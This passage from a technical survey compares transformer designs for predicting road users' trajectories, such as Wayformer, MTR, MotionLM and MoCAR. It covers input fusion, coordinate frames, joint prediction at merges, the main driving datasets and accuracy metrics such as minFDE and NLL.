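Nayakanti and colleagues compared three points at which a model could combine its inputs, which are the target's own history, its neighbours, the road and the traffic lights. Late fusion gives each input its own encoder and combines the four only in the decoder that produces the paths. Early fusion uses a single encoder for all the tokens together. Hierarchical fusion splits the layers between separate encoders and a shared one that follows them.

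Suppose a neighbouring car is waiting in a left-turn lane at a red light. A late-fusion encoder processes the car separately from the lane and the light, so the car's token cannot represent that the car is about to turn or that it has to wait. The decoder can attend to all three, but it has to relate them while also forecasting the target. An early-fusion encoder can add information about the lane and the light to the car's token before decoding.

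The best design depended on how quickly the model had to run. Late fusion gave the most accurate models that ran in under 16 milliseconds, and hierarchical fusion was best between 16 and 32. Above 32 milliseconds, early fusion matched hierarchical fusion. The choice mattered less as the models grew, so Nayakanti and colleagues chose early fusion, the simpler design, for their benchmark entries.

Early fusion does not combine well with factorised attention. Lanes have no time axis, so the model has to copy each map token to every time step before it can apply attention within a step. At Wayformer's maximum input sizes for the Waymo dataset, this makes factorised attention more expensive than full attention:

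| Input | Tokens, full attention | Scores, full attention | Tokens, factorised | Scores, factorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 road users, 11 steps | 704 | 495,616 | 704 | 52,800 |
| Target, 64 neighbours, 32 lights (11 steps each) and 512 road pieces | 1,579 | 2,493,241 | 6,699 | 4,153,380 |

Copying the road pieces adds 5,120 tokens that the feedforward networks must also process. This fits the timings, in which factorising sped up only the late-fusion models, which have a separate encoder for the road and need no copies.

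### Compressing the scene with latent queries

Wayformer also saves time with latent query attention. The first layer uses the same learned queries for every scene. Each computes a weighted average of all the input tokens, and the later layers process only the results, called latents. The Waymo benchmark model has 192 latents. At the maximum input size, the first layer computes 192 × 1,579, or about 303,000 scores, and each later encoder layer computes 192 × 192, or about 37,000. Full attention would need about 2.5 million in every layer. Nayakanti and colleagues measured speed-ups of 2 to 16 times with little or no loss of accuracy.

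The number of latents is fixed, though, so a junction with 64 neighbours gets the same 192 as an empty road. Later layers cannot recover a detail that no latent picks up in the first layer. Average accuracy may hide this loss, because most scenes are less crowded.

Latents also make the attention weights harder to interpret. In STA-LSTM, each spatial weight belongs to a cell that holds at most one vehicle, whereas the decoder's weights in a model with latents apply to latents that mix information about cars, lanes and traffic lights. Estimating a particular car's share would require combining the decoder's weights with those of every earlier attention layer, and the feedforward networks between the layers would make even that estimate approximate.

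### Where the origin lies

Every token needs a position, and a position needs an origin and a direction for the axes. Wayformer and MTR use an agent-centred frame. They shift the scene so that the target is at the origin and rotate it so that the target faces along the x-axis. *nuScenes Knowledge Graph* (2023), which converts a driving dataset into graphs, gives the formula for this step:

$$p_{\text{local}}=R_{\text{target}}^{-1}\left(p_{\text{global}}-p_{\text{target}}\right)$$

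Here $R_{\text{target}}$ is the rotation that turns the x-axis into the target's heading. If the target is at (100, 50) heading north and another car is at (100, 70), the difference is (0, 20), and undoing the quarter turn makes it (20, 0), or 20 metres straight ahead. A target at (−300, 20) heading east, with a car at (−280, 20), also gives (20, 0). The network gets identical numbers in both cases, so it has to produce the same forecast relative to the target. It doesn't need to learn separately how cars follow each other northwards and eastwards.

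The drawback is that the scene has different coordinates for each target, so a model with eight targets has to encode the whole scene eight times. Both the Wayformer and MTR papers list this as a limitation.

Scene Transformer uses a scene-centred frame, in which all road users share one origin. On the Waymo data, that origin is the automated vehicle. One pass produces forecasts for all road users, but the same manoeuvre has different coordinates depending on where it happens, and the network has to learn that these are equivalent. To make this easier to learn, Ngiam and colleagues rotate each training scene by a random angle of up to 90 degrees either way. Combining this rotation with the random removal of some road users lowered the average error for vehicles from 1.30 to 1.18.

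The rotation keeps the automated vehicle at the centre of every scene, so it exposes the model to different headings but does little to help it forecast road users far from the centre. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2023) argue in *MTR++*, a successor to MTR, that a shared origin makes forecasts worse for these road users. This is plausible, but their overall comparison between models does not test it directly, because it does not break down a scene-centred model's errors by distance from the origin.

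Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2024) also argue in *SceneMotion* that a scene-centred model gets only one training example per scene, while an agent-centred model gets one for each road user in it.

### Relative positions

Query-centred frames aim to combine the advantages of both. Each token describes its object in that object's own frame. For a road user, this frame has its origin at the latest position and points in the direction of movement. For a piece of lane, it is centred on the piece and points along it. The tokens therefore contain no information about where the objects are relative to one another, and the attention step has to supply it. For a query token $i$ and another token $j$, with positions $p$ and headings $\theta$, MTR++ computes

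$$r_{ij}=R(-\theta_i)\,(p_j-p_i),\qquad \Delta\theta_{ij}=\theta_j-\theta_i$$

where $R(-\theta_i)$ is a rotation by $-\theta_i$. A car 20 metres ahead has $r_{ij}=(20,0)$. If it is travelling in the same direction, $\Delta\theta_{ij}$ is zero, and if it is oncoming, 180 degrees. The model encodes these numbers as a vector and joins it to $j$'s key, so that the score can depend on where $j$ is from $i$'s point of view. It also adds the vector to $j$'s value.

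These numbers do not change when the scene moves. Rotate everything by an angle $\varphi$ and shift it by $c$. Each position $p$ becomes $R(\varphi)p+c$ and each heading grows by $\varphi$, so

$$R(-\theta_i-\varphi)\left[R(\varphi)p_j+c-R(\varphi)p_i-c\right]=R(-\theta_i)(p_j-p_i)$$

The shift cancels in the difference, the two rotations by $\varphi$ undo each other, and the heading difference stays the same, so every score, weight and output in the network is unchanged. The forecast moves and turns with the scene because it is expressed in the target's frame. An agent-centred model has the same property, but a query-centred model needs to encode the scene only once for all targets.

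The relative position is also added to the value, so a neighbour's value, as well as its weight, can differ between targets. The same car can thus be represented as a vehicle ahead when the target is the car behind it, and as an approaching vehicle when the target is an oncoming car.

QCNet extends the idea to time. *QCNeXt* (2023), which builds on QCNet, describes a local frame in space and time for every element of the scene, so the encoding depends on how long ago something happened rather than on absolute time. *MoCAR* (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026) adapts this approach and describes each pair of elements with four numbers: distance, bearing, difference in heading and, for links over time, the time gap. QCNet passes such numbers through Fourier features (sines and cosines at several frequencies) and a small network, as *Improving Autonomous Driving Safety with POP* (2023) explains. *FutureNet-LOF*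 (2024) points out that a car can also reuse encodings from one moment to the next. In an agent-centred model, by contrast, every coordinate changes as soon as the target moves.

Relative position encodings take more memory than positions in a shared frame. A scene with 576 tokens needs only 576 shared-frame positions but 331,776 relative encodings, one for each pair of tokens. This is one reason models that use relative encodings usually restrict attention to nearby tokens.

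Query-centred models also train on less varied views of the map. They encode each lane once per scene, in the lane's own frame, whereas agent-centred models encode it from the position of every target. Wagner and colleagues consider this a weakness of query-centred models. Their agent-centred model, SceneMotion, trained in 33 hours, compared with 104 for HPTR, which uses relative positions, on the same four graphics cards. But SceneMotion also uses a quarter as many map polylines per target and trained for fewer rounds, so the coordinate frame may explain only part of the difference.

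Agent-centred and query-centred frames both depend on a good estimate of heading. If the target's estimated heading is off by 5 degrees, a point on the road 100 metres ahead moves almost 9 metres sideways in the target's frame, which is more than two lanes. A stationary pedestrian has no direction of movement, so noise in the track can turn the frame by any angle. Benchmarks rarely reveal such errors because, as Wang and colleagues point out, they tend to assume perfect input from perception.

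### Attention to nearby tokens only

Each token in MTR's encoder attends only to its 16 nearest tokens. With 768 map polylines, full attention would need 589,824 scores for the map alone, while attention to 16 neighbours needs 12,288. Shi and colleagues ran out of memory with full attention on that many polylines. They also argue that full attention treats every pair of lanes equally, although the relation between two parallel lanes matters much more for a lane change. With the same map input, local attention was slightly more accurate than full attention, and varying the limit from 4 to 64 neighbours made little difference.

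Attending to only the 16 nearest tokens limits each layer to a short stretch of road. MTR's polylines are about 10 metres long, so a three-lane road with three lane centres and four boundary lines has seven tokens for every 10 metres. The 16 nearest tokens then cover about 23 metres of road, or 11 to 12 metres in each direction, and a single layer cannot reach a car 30 metres ahead. Information can travel perhaps 70 metres through MTR's six encoder layers, but each layer mixes it with information from other nearby tokens.

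This is less of a risk in MTR than it seems, because the decoder attends to the tokens of all road users. A distant car can therefore still affect the forecast, although the encoder may not have captured how that car relates to the target. For the map, the decoder attends only to the 128 polylines nearest to each predicted path.

HiVT (Hierarchical Vector Transformer) handles interactions between distant road users in a separate stage. According to Han and colleagues, it first applies attention to each road user's local surroundings, using relative positions, and then to that road user's past. After adding the lanes, it computes interactions between all pairs of road users. The target therefore receives information about a distant car only as a summary of that car's whole history.

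A limit on the input is more serious, because no later layer can recover what was left out. Wayformer takes the 64 road users closest to the target, and SceneMotion takes 48, along with the 128 nearest map polylines. For example, a car may be waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic outside a stadium, with 70 pedestrians on the pavement beside it. An approaching car 120 metres away at 20 m/s will arrive in six seconds, well within the eight-second horizon, and it is probably what the driver is waiting for. The pedestrians fill all 64 places, so the approaching car is missing from the model's input. A fixed radius of 100 metres would also exclude it, even if the pavement were empty. Ranking by time to arrival instead of distance would keep this car, but selecting the inputs would then require a rough forecast.

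### Encoders of 2025 and 2026

Some recent models do use a rough forecast, but to place the window rather than to rank road users. The model in *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling* (2026) builds a second local frame around the endpoint it predicted at the previous time step. It encodes everything within a set radius of that point, in addition to the target's usual surroundings. It can therefore take into account a car near a junction that the target will reach in several seconds, even if that car is far from the target now. The weakness is that if the driver turns off earlier than predicted, the extra context describes a place the car will not go.

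*DONUT* (2025) predicts a short piece of the path, shifts the reference point to the end of that piece, and predicts the next one from there. A single network handles both the observed past and the predicted future, so the model has no separate encoder and decoder for road users' motion. It still uses QCNet's local frames and relative positions.

MoCAR also works in steps and rebuilds the set of nearby lanes and road users around each predicted endpoint. It drops both the learned queries that many models use to start each alternative path and the extra stage that refines the paths afterwards. But each of its blocks applies attention over time, then to the map, then to other road users, using relative positions throughout. Xu and colleagues say they took these parts from earlier work. *Mode-as-Sequence* uses QCNet's encoder and changes only the decoder.

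These models therefore differ from QCNet mostly in how they predict future trajectories, and their scene encoding stays close to QCNet's. None of them returns to Scene Transformer's shared scene-wide frame. MoCAR does change the token, which represents a short stretch of path instead of a single moment. The network compresses each stretch into one vector that records its shape and the change in position and heading from start to end. A temporal attention weight therefore applies to a whole stretch and cannot show which moment within it mattered.

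## Predicting several road users together

Once the scene is encoded, a decoder must produce several possible paths for each target. When two targets are about to use the same stretch of road, their predicted paths must also be consistent with each other. Attention to past motion cannot guarantee this, because who goes first at a merge often depends on moves that neither driver has made yet.

### Queries and intention points

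Many transformer decoders start with a set of queries, one per mode. Each query attends to the encoded road users and map, and a small network turns the result into a path and a score. The queries have to start out different, or they would all produce the same path. Some models learn a separate starting vector for each query. MTR ties each query to an anchor, a place where the target might end up.

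Shi and colleagues call these places intention points. They group the endpoints of recorded paths in the training data into 64 clusters for each type of road user, and use the centres of the clusters as the intention points. Each endpoint is measured relative to the road user's starting position and heading. For a car, a point far ahead represents carrying on at speed, a point close by represents stopping, and a point to the left represents a left turn.

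MTR's decoder has six layers. In each layer, the 64 queries attend to one another, to the road users and to the map near the path predicted so far. Every query outputs a whole path and a probability, and the next layer searches around the new endpoint. In training, only the query whose intention point is closest to the true endpoint learns from the recorded path, so each query specialises in one region. The Waymo contest accepts six paths per target, so MTR picks six in order of probability, skipping any that end within 2.5 metres of one already picked.

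Replacing six freely learned queries with 64 anchored ones raised mean average precision (mAP) from 0.26 to 0.31. This score is higher when a model assigns more confidence to paths that turn out close to the true one. The comparison changes both the number and the type of queries, so anchoring may not explain the whole gain. Another version of MTR has only six queries and trains whichever path comes closest to the recording. The best of its six paths had a lower average error than full MTR's (0.52 metres against 0.60), but its mAP was much lower (0.32 against 0.42). MTR's larger set of anchored queries seems to help more with judging which futures are likely than with drawing accurate paths.

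MTR and two successors won Waymo's *Motion Prediction* challenge in 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to *Enhancing System Self-Awareness and Trust of AI* (2025). But the intention points are the same in every scene, so some may lie inside a building. *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction* (2025) makes the points for vehicles depend on the scene. The gain it highlights is for pedestrians, even though their points stayed fixed. Their mAP rose by 7% with scene-dependent vehicle points and by 10% with a mixture of fixed and scene-dependent ones. The change could have affected pedestrians only indirectly, through parts of the network that all types share. Chance differences between training runs could also explain the gain.

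### Two cars at a merge

MTR forecasts each road user separately. Suppose that cars A and B approach a merge and exactly one of them goes first: A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Separate forecasts can get each car exactly right and still be wrong about the pair:

| Outcome | True probability | Product of separate forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| A goes, B waits | 0.60 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |
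| B goes, A waits | 0.40 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| Both go | 0 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |
| Both wait | 0 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 |

The product of the two cars' separate forecasts puts 48% of the probability on outcomes that never occur. It also makes a collision and a standoff each more likely than B going first, which happens in 40% of cases. More accurate forecasts for each car would not help, since these are already perfect. If A goes first with probability $p$, the share of probability on outcomes that never occur is $2p(1-p)$. This share is 18% when $p$ is 0.9 and reaches its maximum of 50% when the cars are equally likely to go first.

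Shi and colleagues nevertheless build MTR's joint forecasts this way. Two road users with six predicted paths each give 36 possible pairs, and MTR outputs the six pairs with the highest products of the two paths' probabilities.

### Scoring pairs of paths

One remedy is to keep the separate forecasts but change how the model combines them. *MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023) describes two earlier examples. JFP learns a score for each pair of paths, so it can give a low score to a pair that collides. M2I labels one road user as the influencer and the other as the reactor, then forecasts the reactor's path given the influencer's.

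Ruling out the impossible pairs isn't enough. In the merge example, that leaves 0.36 for A going first and 0.16 for B, which rescale to 69% and 31% instead of 60% and 40%. To correct this, the learned scores would also have to weight B going first 1.5 times as heavily as A going first.

In results listed by Wagner and colleagues, adding JFP to Wayformer raised the joint mAP from 0.16 to 0.17 and cut the average error from 0.99 to 0.95 metres on Waymo's interactive scenes. JFP can only choose among paths that already exist. If A doesn't slow down just enough to slot in behind B in any of its six paths, scoring the paths cannot add one where it does. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of road users. Eight road users with six paths each can combine in about 1.7 million ways. JFP scores them two road users at a time, which takes only 1,008 scores, but no score then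 covers three road users at once.

### Modes for the whole scene

Each mode can also be a future for the whole scene, with one path per road user and a single probability. SceneMotion encodes the surroundings of each of eight targets in that target's own frame and compresses them into 128 tokens. It adds tokens that describe where each frame lies in the scene, and six attention layers then combine the information from all eight targets. A decoder turns six learned anchors into six scene-wide modes.

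Wagner and colleagues link the paths through the training rule, which picks the one mode whose paths have the lowest average error across the whole scene and trains only that mode. If training picked the best path for each car separately, it might improve A's third path and B's fifth, with nothing to link them. In the merge example, one mode can come to represent A going first, with probability 0.6, and another B going first, with probability 0.4. However, six modes may be too few for a busy scene, because four separate merges with two possible outcomes each have 16 combined outcomes.

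To see whether the modes were consistent, Wagner and colleagues measured the share of road users with a predicted position within 2.5 metres of someone else's at the same moment. The share was 29% when they merged the paths from all six modes, 14% within individual modes and 7% within the most probable mode. Some of the difference is expected, because merging compares each path with six of another road user's paths instead of one. Road users within 2.5 metres of each other are also not necessarily in conflict. They may be pedestrians walking side by side, for example.

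*QCNeXt* adds attention between road users within each future. Its decoder has a grid of vectors with one row per future and one column per road user. Attention along a row lets each road user's path depend on the paths of the others in the same future. Attention down a column compares alternative futures for the same road user. The decoder predicts paths two seconds at a time, up to six seconds, then uses them as anchors and refines them. To score a future, it combines the vectors of all road users with attention, so that parked cars and others that do little count for less.

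Ngiam and colleagues had found that predicting road users jointly made the predictions for each one somewhat less accurate, but QCNeXt predicted them jointly without this loss. In the roughly one-fifth of Argoverse 2 scenes where only one road user's prediction is scored, its final error was 1.24 metres, compared with 1.28 metres for QCNet, which predicts road users separately.

MTR++ uses attention between road users' possible futures. Each intention query attends to the queries with the nearest intention points, including those of other targets. A's query for going first can therefore use information from B's query for the same stretch of road. On separate forecasts, Shi and colleagues measured an mAP of 0.375 for the full model and 0.351 for a version without attention between the queries of different targets. But MTR++ still multiplies the road users' separate probabilities to get a joint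 forecast, so the problem in the merge example remains.

### Predicting who will interact

BeTop, the design that Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Multi-Agent Behavioral Topology for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, propose, first predicts which road users will interact. It borrows from braid theory, the mathematics of how strands cross. In road user $i$'s frame, each path becomes a strand that shows sideways position over time. The label for a pair is

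$$e_{ij}=\max_t I\left(f_i(y_i^t),\,f_j(y_j^t)\right)$$

where $f_i$ and $f_j$ convert the two paths into strands, and $I$ is 1 if they cross at time $t$ and 0 otherwise. The recorded futures supply these labels for training, so nobody has to mark interactions by hand.

The decoder predicts the labels and the paths together, layer by layer. For each mode, the target then attends only to the road users with the highest predicted chance of interaction. A car 80 metres away on a crossing path can therefore take priority over a closer one that is driving away. As the formula is written, though, the label is 1 whichever car goes first, so the path decoder still has to predict the order.

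Liu and colleagues compared BeTop's labels with the interacting pairs marked in the Waymo data. The labels were right for 96.7% of pairs, but so few pairs interact that a method can have high accuracy without identifying them well. The pairs used by JFP reached 95.5% but were no better than chance at telling interacting pairs from others, with an AUC of 0.50. (AUC is the probability that a method ranks a random interacting pair above a random non-interacting one.) BeTop's labels had an AUC of 0.73, and choosing the six nearest road users in the recorded future gave 0.70. BeTop's labels are yes-or-no, so an AUC of 0.73 means that they catch only about half of the marked pairs. Even so, Liu and colleagues report a 4.1% gain in joint mAP over earlier models.

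### Half a second at a time

The designs above produce long stretches of path at once. MotionLM instead builds eight-second paths in 16 half-second steps, much as a language model produces text word by word. At each step, it picks one of 169 motion tokens for every road user. A token combines one of 13 options for each of two directions. Each option is a change from the previous half-second's movement, so the zero option repeats that movement.

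With $a_t^n$ for road user $n$'s token at step $t$, $A_{<t}$ for everyone's earlier tokens and $S$ for the encoded scene, the probability of a joint future is

$$P(A_1,\dots,A_T\mid S)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\prod_{n=1}^{N}P(a_t^n\mid A_{<t},S)$$

The inner product means that road users choose independently within a step, so in the merge example both cars may start to accelerate in the same half-second. At the next step, each car's choice depends on the other's acceleration, so one of them can back off. Seff and colleagues justify the interval with human reaction times, since drivers generally need at least half a second to lift off the accelerator when a car ahead brakes. MotionLM samples many such futures and groups them into six joint modes.

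This order in time also matters when a planner needs to predict how others would react to a given move. Suppose an automated car has stopped behind another car. In recorded traffic, the car behind usually moves off because the one in front has done so. A model that receives the automated car's whole future path may therefore predict that the front car will move too, and rate a move as safe when it would cause a rear-end collision. MotionLM avoids this error by predicting other road users' motion only from the steps taken so far. Although revealing the whole path can mislead a planner, it scored better when Seff and colleagues tested it, improving accuracy by 8.2% over separate forecasts, compared with 3.7% for the step-by-step version.

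*SMART* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) extends step-by-step generation to simulating all the traffic in a scene. It represents motion as half-second tokens, each a typical piece of recorded motion, and divides the map into pieces up to five metres long. At each step, a road user attends to its own past, then to map pieces and other road users within 50 metres. As with the distance limits described earlier, a fast oncoming car may come within range only shortly before the two meet.

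The SMART paper also shows that accurate paths do not guarantee realistic interaction. In a Waymo contest for simulated traffic, QCNeXt's closest paths had an average error of 1.08 metres, compared with 1.57 for Trajeglish, an earlier model that, like SMART, uses motion tokens. But QCNeXt scored 0.57 for the realism of its interactions, while Trajeglish scored 0.78 and SMART 0.80.

### How often road users need to attend to each other

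Seff and colleagues tested how much the repeated attention contributes by changing how often two road users attend to each other during the eight seconds. In the lowest setting, each has access only to the other's initial state, which amounts to separate forecasts. These are the averages for eight separately trained copies of the model:

| Times in 8 s | Average error (m) | Final error (m) | Miss rate | Joint mAP | Overlap |
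|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.068 | 2.478 | 0.511 | 0.156 | 4.0% |
| 2 | 1.063 | 2.451 | 0.509 | 0.155 | – |
| 4 | 1.051 | 2.426 | 0.504 | 0.159 | – |
| 8 | 1.042 | 2.406 | 0.501 | 0.164 | – |
| 16 | 1.035 | 2.389 | 0.494 | 0.169 | 2.9% |

Seff and colleagues report overlap, the rate at which the predicted outlines of two road users collide, only for the two extremes. Between them, overlap fell by 28%, while the average error fell by 3% and joint mAP rose by 8%. These accuracy gains are two to three times the standard deviation between copies, so they are probably real, but most single steps are within the noise. Attention during the rollout therefore does more to keep the predicted paths from colliding than to bring them closer to the recorded ones.

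Accuracy scores can hide this benefit, as the results on Waymo's interactive test scenes suggest:

| Model | How it forms joint futures | Joint mAP | Miss rate | Average error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene Transformer | Scene-wide modes | 0.119 | 0.494 | 0.98 |
| SceneMotion | Scene-wide modes | 0.179 | 0.533 | 1.00 |
| MTR | Product of separate forecasts | 0.204 | 0.441 | 0.92 |
| MotionLM, eight copies combined | Step by step | 0.218 | 0.412 | 0.89 |
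| MTR++ | Product, with attention between queries | 0.233 | 0.414 | 0.88 |

MTR++ has the highest mAP even though it multiplies probabilities. The models differ in many ways besides their joint decoding, but the contest's rules are also lenient. They allow six guesses for two road users, enough to include all four outcomes of the merge example, and only the best guess is used to calculate the average error.

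Differences in overlap rate are larger. Seff and colleagues compared forecasts for test scenes and found overlap rates of 7.5% for a simple LSTM model, 4.3% for Scene Transformer, 2.7% for JFP and 2.6% for MotionLM. JFP, which scores pairs of finished paths, avoided collisions almost as well as MotionLM, which generates the paths together.

### Computing time and accumulated error

Step-by-step models need many samples to estimate how likely each future is. A single copy of MotionLM takes 20 milliseconds to generate 16 joint futures for two road users and 138 milliseconds for 256. Its joint mAP drops from 0.169 with 512 samples to 0.154 with 32. That drop is larger than the gain from attending 16 times instead of once. Combining eight copies raises mAP to 0.215 but multiplies the computation, and Wagner and colleagues regard the combined version as too slow for real-time use. Their single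 SceneMotion model has a higher joint mAP than a single copy of MotionLM (0.179 against 0.169 on the validation scenes), but also a higher miss rate.

Attention between whole futures is cheaper. For 32 targets, it adds 20 milliseconds to MTR++, bringing the total to 118.

Errors can also build up from step to step. During training, MotionLM receives the recorded tokens for all earlier steps, but in use it continues from its own predictions. If an early token puts a car slightly too far left, the next step starts from a position that may be rare in the training data, and the error can grow. Seff and colleagues acknowledge this risk but found no need to add noise in training, perhaps because coarse tokens already hide small errors.

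SMART adds noise by sometimes replacing the best-matching token with another close match, so the model learns to continue from slightly wrong positions. When Wu, Gao and colleagues trained the model on the nuPlan dataset and tested it on Waymo scenes, the noise raised the interaction score from 0.70 to about 0.75. The noise made almost no difference when both training and test data came from Waymo.

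### Longer steps in 2025 and 2026

More recent models use fewer steps. DONUT can advance one second at a time and MoCAR 1.5 seconds, so MoCAR covers a six-second horizon in four steps. On the same graphics card, Xu and colleagues measured 127 milliseconds per scene for DONUT, 67 for MoCAR, and 36 for QCNet, which does not work this way. With one-second steps, MoCAR took 98 milliseconds, so about half of its speed advantage over DONUT comes from the longer steps.

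MoCAR also replaces the fixed vocabulary of MotionLM and SMART with continuous codes, and passes each predicted code directly to the next step. Converting each code into a path and encoding that path again instead raised the final error from 1.17 to 1.21 metres, mostly through errors later in the path. Step-by-step prediction helps most on turns, where the relevant lanes and neighbours change. On paths that turn by at least 45 degrees, MoCAR's final error was 1.99 metres, compared with 2.37 metres for QCNet. On other paths, the errors were 1.07 and 1.10 metres. Xu and colleagues warn that errors can still accumulate, especially in rare or sharp manoeuvres.

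Three-second steps raised MoCAR's final error by only 0.03 metres, but that error is measured for one target at a time. Longer steps may increase the error more when two road users have to react to each other. With 1.5-second steps, their predictions exchange information about five times in eight seconds. In MotionLM's experiment, reducing the number of exchanges from 16 to between four and eight removed roughly 40% to 75% of the gain in joint mAP.

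MoCAR's training also does not enforce consistent scenes. Nearby road users attend to one another within the same mode, but training picks the best mode for each road user separately. Car A's first mode can therefore be trained on a recording in which A went first, and car B's first mode on one in which B went first. The training rule does not prevent a forecast in which both cars go.

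## Datasets and accuracy measures

The errors quoted so far were calculated from different recordings with several formulas, over prediction horizons of one to eight seconds. A final error of one metre is poor when predicting a motorway car's position one second ahead, but very good when predicting the position of a car at a junction eight seconds ahead.

### Six datasets

Researchers record traffic either from above, with drones or cameras on buildings, or from a car fitted with sensors. A view from above captures every vehicle on one short stretch of road for a long time. A sensor car covers far more road, but it usually passes each place briefly and misses anything hidden behind other vehicles.

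| Dataset | Place | Size | History | Horizon | Road users | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM | Two motorways in California | 1.5 hours, 9,206 vehicles | Not fixed | Not fixed | Almost all cars, 3% trucks | None |
| highD | Six motorway sites near Cologne | 16.5 hours, 110,000 vehicles | Not fixed | Not fixed | Cars and trucks | Lane markings, speed limits |
| INTERACTION | 11 sites in the US, China, Germany and Bulgaria | 16.5 hours, about 40,000 vehicles | Not fixed | 3 s | Mostly vehicles | Lanes, right of way |
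| nuScenes | Boston and Singapore | 5.5 hours, 1,000 scenes | 2 s | 6 s | 23 labelled classes, only vehicles predicted | Lanes in 2D |
| Waymo Open Motion | Six US cities | 574 hours, 104,000 scenes | 1 s | 8 s | Vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists | Lanes in 3D, crosswalks, traffic signals |
| Argoverse 2 | Six US cities | 763 hours, 250,000 scenes | 5 s | 6 s | Vehicles, buses, motorcyclists, cyclists, pedestrians | Lanes in 3D, crosswalks, drivable area |

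NGSIM, highD and INTERACTION were all filmed from above. Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018) filmed German motorways from a drone beside the road for *The highD Dataset*, and compared their tracks with those of NGSIM. Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2019) filmed busy roundabouts, merges and junctions for *INTERACTION Dataset*, mostly by drone. Users of NGSIM and highD choose their own history length and prediction horizon, so STA-LSTM forecasts one second ahead on NGSIM, while CS-LSTM forecasts five.

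The other three datasets come from cars fitted with sensors. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) is a general driving dataset that researchers also use for prediction. It has labels only twice a second (*Multi-modal Transformer Path Prediction for Autonomous Vehicle*, 2022), while the Waymo data and *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) have ten frames a second. Temporal attention has about five time steps to weight in nuScenes, 11 in the Waymo data and 50 in Argoverse 2.

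The recorded paths also differ in quality. Unlike Waymo's cleaned-up tracks, those in Argoverse 2 contain the usual errors of a real-time tracker, so part of a model's measured error on Argoverse 2 comes from errors in the ground truth.

### NGSIM's errors and shared roads

NGSIM's tracks have more serious faults. Seven cameras filmed I-80 and eight filmed US-101, each covering part of the road, and many errors occur where one camera's view joins the next. Krajewski and colleagues found that the outlines rarely match the vehicles, and that some contain little but road surface. Speeds and accelerations are sometimes physically impossible. The data also put some vehicles in the same lane when they were driving side by side, which creates false collisions.

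Smoothing removes some of these faults. Krajewski and colleagues cite an earlier analysis, which concluded that correcting the rest would require tracking the vehicles again from the original video, which is not public. In highD, by comparison, the average position error is below 3 cm in each direction.

Random noise in the tracks raises every model's error by a similar amount. Systematic faults are worse because a model can learn them. If tracks tend to jump where two camera views meet, a model that receives absolute positions could learn to predict the jump, which would lower its measured error. STA-LSTM's error at one second was about 5 mm lower than CS-LSTM's, so even a small effect of this sort could affect the comparison.

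Training and testing on the same road is a separate risk. NGSIM covers only 500 to 640 metres of each motorway, so the test vehicles use the same lanes and ramps as the training vehicles, in similar traffic. No vehicle in the data averages more than 75 km/h, although the speed limit is 105 km/h. A low error under these conditions is weak evidence of accuracy on another road, or on the same road at night. If the vehicles are split at random, a car in the test set can also appear as a neighbour in training scenes, so the network has already received part of the path it must later predict.

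Sensor-car datasets reduce this risk but don't eliminate it. Ettinger and colleagues split the Waymo scenes by date and vehicle, so all of one car's driving on a given day is in either the training set or the test set, but another car's scenes of the same streets may be in the other set. Wilson and colleagues split Argoverse 2 at random, and many of its scenes may share an intersection.

A model can be less accurate on a dataset it was not trained on. Wilson and colleagues trained one version of WIMP, an attention-based model, on each of the two Argoverse datasets. On test scenes from the first dataset, the version trained on that dataset had a final error of 1.14 metres for the best of six predicted paths, compared with 2.05 metres for the version trained on Argoverse 2. Some of the difference may arise because the second version was trained to predict six seconds ahead instead of three.

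*COTTA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested QCNet, trained on Argoverse 2, on recordings from two Korean cities. Its final error at four seconds was 1.46 metres. Retraining only the decoder on Korean data reduced this to 0.44 metres. But the two recording cars followed fixed routes, so the retrained model may have learned both Korean driving and those particular streets. Oddly, a model trained from scratch had a lower average error than QCNet without retraining (0.54 metres against 0.77) but almost twice the final error.

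### Distance from the recorded path

The simplest scores compare one predicted path with the recorded one. RMSE, which the motorway studies use, is calculated separately for each moment $t$ over $N$ cases:

$$\text{RMSE}_t=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\hat y_{i,t}-y_{i,t}\rVert^2}$$

Here $y$ is the recorded position and $\hat y$ is the predicted one. Because RMSE squares the errors, four errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 metres give an RMSE of 2.6 metres, although their average is 2 metres.

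When a model outputs $K$ paths, most benchmarks score only the closest. With $\hat y^k_t$ for path $k$ at moment $t$, and $T$ for the last moment,

$$\text{minADE}=\min_k\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert\hat y^k_t-y_t\rVert,\qquad \text{minFDE}=\min_k\lVert\hat y^k_T-y_T\rVert$$

Joint scores average the distance over all road users in each mode and then take the minimum over modes. They are stricter because a model can't combine car A's path from its first mode with car B's from its fourth.

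The miss rate is the share of cases in which no predicted path ends close enough to the true position. Argoverse 2 sets the limit at 2 metres. Waymo uses a rectangle aligned with the road user's heading, because ending up in the wrong lane is a different mistake from being slightly late. For a target moving at 11 m/s or more, the limits at eight seconds are 3 metres to either side and 6 metres ahead or behind. They shrink at lower speeds, to half that size at 1.4 m/s and below. In a joint prediction, one road user outside its rectangle makes the whole mode a miss.

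### Scores that use the probabilities

The distance scores ignore how likely the model considered each path. Argoverse 2 ranks entries by brier-minFDE, which adds a penalty for a low probability on the closest path:

$$\text{brier-minFDE}=\text{minFDE}+(1-p_{k^*})^2$$

where $k^*$ is the path with the closest endpoint and $p_{k^*}$ its probability. The penalty can never exceed 1 metre.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) takes the whole forecast into account. It requires a probability distribution rather than bare paths, so models usually surround each path with a Gaussian of predicted width $\Sigma$:

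$$\text{NLL}=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mathcal N\left(y_t\mid\hat y^k_t,\Sigma^k_t\right)$$

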